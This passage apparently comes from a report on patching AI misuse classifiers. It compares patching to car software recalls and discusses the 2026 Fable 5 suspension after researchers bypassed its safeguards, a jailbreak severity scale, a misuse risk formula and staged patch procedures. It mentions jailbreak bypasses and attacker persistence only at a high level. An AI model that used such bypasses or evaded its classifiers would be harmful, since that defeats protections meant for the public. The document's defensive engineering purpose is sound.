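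The braking test is good evidence that a patch elsewhere can be made without delaying the brakes, but it does not show that a patch to the brake software would be correct. The guarantee also depends on engineers measuring the longest running times accurately. Liu and colleagues designed Patchlings for the strictest safety level but have not had it certified. Patchlings also cannot fully withdraw a patch.

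An AI provider could limit a patch in a similar way by leaving its tested classifier alone and adding a small one that detects only the new jailbreak. Requests that the small classifier doesn't flag would be handled as before, so testers could concentrate on the ones it does. Retraining the main classifier may work better in the long run, but it can change the outcome for any request. The added check also needs spare time, which the provider would have to reserve, as Patchlings does.

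### A camera repair that could disable the brakes

In spring 2025 Volvo updated the software in some of its electric and hybrid cars to fix a rear-view camera problem. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, traced a brake defect to that update. If a driver coasted downhill for about a minute and a half in certain driving modes without touching the brake pedal, the brakes could fail completely when the driver next pressed it.

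Volvo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) that it had released the faulty software on 25 April. According to its revised report of 24 June, the first complaint arrived on 13 May, but Volvo did not reproduce the fault until 11 June. It warned owners the next day and had a replacement ready by 16 June. The recall covered 11,469 cars, and Volvo knew of three accidents, none with injuries. A month later, about 1,000 cars still did not have the new software.

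CBT News reports that the software package for the camera repair also made the brake pedal feel less stiff after the car started, and that this change may have caused the defect. It says only dealers installed the package, whereas NHTSA describes an over-the-air update. If CBT News is right about the pedal, an impact analysis limited to the camera would have missed the danger. A short brake test could have missed it too, because the fault appeared only after a long descent.

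In December, Volvo also replaced its camera recall, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2025) states that cars already repaired under the original recall need a new remedy. The update was meant to improve safety rather than security, but a security patch can go wrong in the same way, particularly if developers add unrelated improvements to it.

### The Fable 5 suspension and patch

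In June 2026, businesses that had built products on Claude Fable 5 lost the model for almost three weeks and then got it back with a different classifier. Suppose one of them sells a tool that debugs its customers' software. The business claims that the tool is available 99.9 per cent of the time, fixes 80 per cent of a standard set of bugs, and finishes at least 90 per cent of its tasks without a false block. The table shows what happens to these invented claims over the dates Anthropic gives.

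| Date in 2026 | What happened | Effect on the company's claims |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 | If the company switches to it, results for bug fixes and false blocks on its old model no longer apply |
| By 12 June | The US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards | The test results still apply, but the company should expect the classifier to change |
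| 12 June | The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users | The availability claim is false, and the other results do not apply to a substitute model |
| 26 June | The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for some US organisations | No change, unless the company is one of them |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 | Still unavailable |
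| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier | The model is available again, but the company must repeat its tests for false blocks and bug fixes |

The controls barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the model. They took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. With such a check, millions of Americans could have kept their access, but all users would have had to prove their nationality to use a chatbot.

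An availability target of 99.9 per cent allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. A 19-day suspension uses up 52 years of that allowance. Anthropic's automatic fallback does not cover outages, so a company that relied on Fable 5 needed its own way to switch to another model. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. Businesses that used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services may have waited beyond 1 July, since Anthropic promised only to restore access there as quickly as possible.

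The new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure applies only to this technique, and an attacker can try the technique repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one answer. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help the attacker.

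Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how many more. If the patch doubled the false-block rate from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of requests and blocks were independent, the share of 200-request tasks that finish without a false block would fall from 90.5 to about 82 per cent. The debugging company's claim that 90 per cent of tasks do so would then no longer be true.

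The company would also need to retest its claim about bug fixes, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 fixes fewer bugs than Fable 5, the company's success rate falls even though Fable 5 has not changed.

### Deciding how fast to patch

After restoring the model, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with industry partners. Developers would use the scale to decide which jailbreaks need the fastest response. It runs from CJS-0 (information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes.

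| Axis | Question | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | It speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack does it work for? | The same technique works for many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It works on the first or second try |
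| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It is already public |

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a fix will take a long time or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

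On this scale, the Amazon bypass would probably rank near the bottom, because weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic still patched it in less than three weeks and accepted more false blocks as a result. The export controls gave Anthropic a strong reason to hurry, which none of the four axes measures.

None of the axes measures how much the patch would harm legitimate users either. It makes sense to leave that harm out of the severity level, because a jailbreak is no less dangerous when its patch harms more users. But a developer needs both figures to decide when to patch.

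Suppose a rough patch for a jailbreak is ready today, but it would cause 20,000 extra false blocks a day, each doing 1 unit of harm, until a better version replaces it. If the jailbreak leads to one additional harmful answer every ten days and each does 100,000 units of harm, waiting for the better version causes 10,000 units of harm a day, half as much as the rough patch would. The developer should then wait. If each harmful answer does 1 million units of harm, waiting causes 100,000 units a day, and the developer should release the rough patch now.

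### One argument for misuse and reliability

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out the misuse side of an assurance argument for an imaginary AI assistant. Their main claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm from misuse above an agreed threshold. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they spend evading the safeguards. A formula then converts those times into a yearly risk:

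R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates R with and without the protected assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

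Safeguards reduce the risk by making attacks take longer, so fewer attackers persist. In a simplified example with invented figures, ten people a year attempt an attack. With an unprotected model, anyone who works for 20 days has a 5 per cent chance of success. If half of them persist that long, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.25 a year. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days and only a tenth persist for all 60, the number falls to 0.05. Without any AI, it would be 0.02, so the protected model adds 0.03 expected successes a year.

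Suppose a new jailbreak reduces the 40 days to five, and 45 per cent of the attackers persist for the 25 days they now need. The expected number of successes rises to 0.225, of which the assistant adds 0.205, about seven times as much as before. With a threshold of 0.1, the developer would have to act.

Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer keeps testing after release and corrects a dangerous deployment within a month. In one of their simulations, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so correcting the deployment within a month was fast enough. They warn that a month would be too slow if someone could cause great harm within days, and that the numbers in their model are highly uncertain.

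The hypothetical developer also updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours. None of the claims in the argument covers legitimate users, and daily updates would make a claim about them hard to support. A hospital that tested 100 requests a day for two months to confirm a false-block rate below 0.05 per cent would have tested about 60 different versions of the system.

A joint argument would cover both security and reliability. Bloomfield and colleagues expect security controls to conflict with reliability and availability, and say that designers may have to compromise. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) includes a risk assessment step in which analysts resolve these conflicts, show that the tradeoffs are satisfactory and record their decisions. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) found little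 guidance on structuring a combined argument. For the hospital's assistant, the main claims could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What to do after a patch | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds no more than the agreed risk of misuse | Timed attacks by testers | Repeat the attacks, including variations on the new jailbreak | Provider |
| Toxicologists get a correct, usable answer within 30 seconds | Results on real clinical questions | Run the same questions again | Hospital or its software supplier |
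| The remaining conflicts between misuse and reliability are acceptable | A signed decision that gives both sets of figures | Decide again if either figure has moved past an agreed limit | Provider and hospital |
| Staff use the version that the tests covered | A version number for the model and each classifier | Compare the number with the one in the test records | Hospital, if the provider supplies the number |
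| Later changes will not weaken these claims unnoticed | A patch procedure and records of its use | Check that the provider followed it | Provider or an outside auditor |

Neither organisation can complete this argument alone, because the provider cannot judge how a blocked answer affects a patient and the hospital cannot test the new classifier against a secret jailbreak.

### A patch procedure

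The provider should begin with an impact analysis like the record that R156 requires. The analysis should list the purpose of the patch, every change in the package, the kinds of request the patch may affect and the test results that will no longer apply. For the Fable 5 patch, the list would have included routine coding and debugging, so the debugging company would have known to check its claims. Improvements that are not urgent should wait for another release.

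The next step is to test both the old and new versions for misuse and false blocks. The misuse tests should include variations that the developers did not use in training, because a classifier can learn the exact wording of a reported jailbreak and miss a paraphrase. The tests for false blocks should include complete tasks as well as single questions. Suppose the old version blocks 5 of 10,000 legitimate requests and the new one blocks 25, including 4 of those 5. Testers can read all 21 new false blocks, which may show what the new classifier is reacting to.

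Some differences may have nothing to do with the patch. When Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart in a simulator, the timing varied from one run to the next, so they could not assume that a different result came from a change to the system. Language models' answers vary too, so testers should run the old version twice to see how much its results differ before comparing it with the new one.

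The provider can then release the patch in stages, perhaps starting with a shadow deployment, which blocks nothing, and then applying the patch to 1 per cent of traffic. For a service with 10 million requests a week, that is 100,000 requests, enough to distinguish a false-block rate of 0.05 per cent (about 50 blocks) from one of 0.1 per cent (about 100). A trial on 1,000 requests would probably produce no more than one or two false blocks at either rate.

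Releasing a patch to only a small share of accounts at first leaves most of the service open to the jailbreak. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, the provider could patch all public accounts at once and release the patch more slowly to verified customers, who are much less likely to be attackers. This would give a verified hospital, for example, time to run its own tests.

Before the release, the provider should also decide what would make it reverse the patch. It might reverse it if the false-block rate rises above twice its old level, or if the system fails any one of a list of essential tasks, such as answering a question about treating an overdose. Someone on duty needs the authority to reverse the patch when either happens, without calling a meeting.

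Returning to the old classifier would reopen the jailbreak, but the provider could remove the faulty patch and temporarily send only the affected kind of request to a weaker model. Jeep's manufacturer took a similar temporary measure in October 2025, when an over-the-air update could make some Wrangler hybrids lose power while driving. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the regulator had received more than 200 complaints by 14 October. The manufacturer prevented further power losses by changing a policy on its own servers while it worked on a permanent repair for the 24,238 recalled cars.

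Businesses that build on the model need notice of the patch, preferably before it takes effect. R156 lists what to tell car owners about an update, including its purpose, any changes to the car's functions and anything that will not work during installation. An AI provider's notice should add the new version number, the topics affected and the expected change in false blocks. It can include these details without describing the jailbreak.

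When the hospital receives the notice, it should mark the claims that depend on the old classifier as unsupported and rerun its stored questions. Until the patched system passes, the hospital can continue to use for toxicology a model it has already tested, if the provider still offers one.

### When a patch cannot wait

Attackers will not stop while a provider tests a patch, which is a good reason to release some patches first and test them afterwards. Suppose the tests take two hours and the jailbreak leads to one additional harmful answer a day, which does 100,000 units of harm. Waiting for the tests would then allow about 8,000 units of harm on average.

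Skipping the tests can also do harm. If one untested patch in five wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the service's 1.4 million daily requests, and staff take a day to notice, the expected harm is about 14,000 units. This is more than the expected harm from delaying the patch for two hours of testing, so the provider should test first. But if a harmful answer does 1 million units of harm, the delay's expected harm is about 83,000 units, and the provider should release the patch immediately and run the tests while it is in use.

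In either case, the provider can shorten the delay by preparing its test questions, customer contacts and conditions for reversing the patch in advance. If the tests take only ten minutes, the provider will rarely need to skip them. Clymer and colleagues also recommend practising the response to a new jailbreak before deployment.

An emergency patch should block as little as possible and have an expiry date. The provider should notify customers that it has not yet measured the false blocks, so that a hospital can send urgent questions elsewhere. If the tests are still unfinished when the patch expires, the person in charge should have to approve an extension after seeing how many users the patch has blocked so far.
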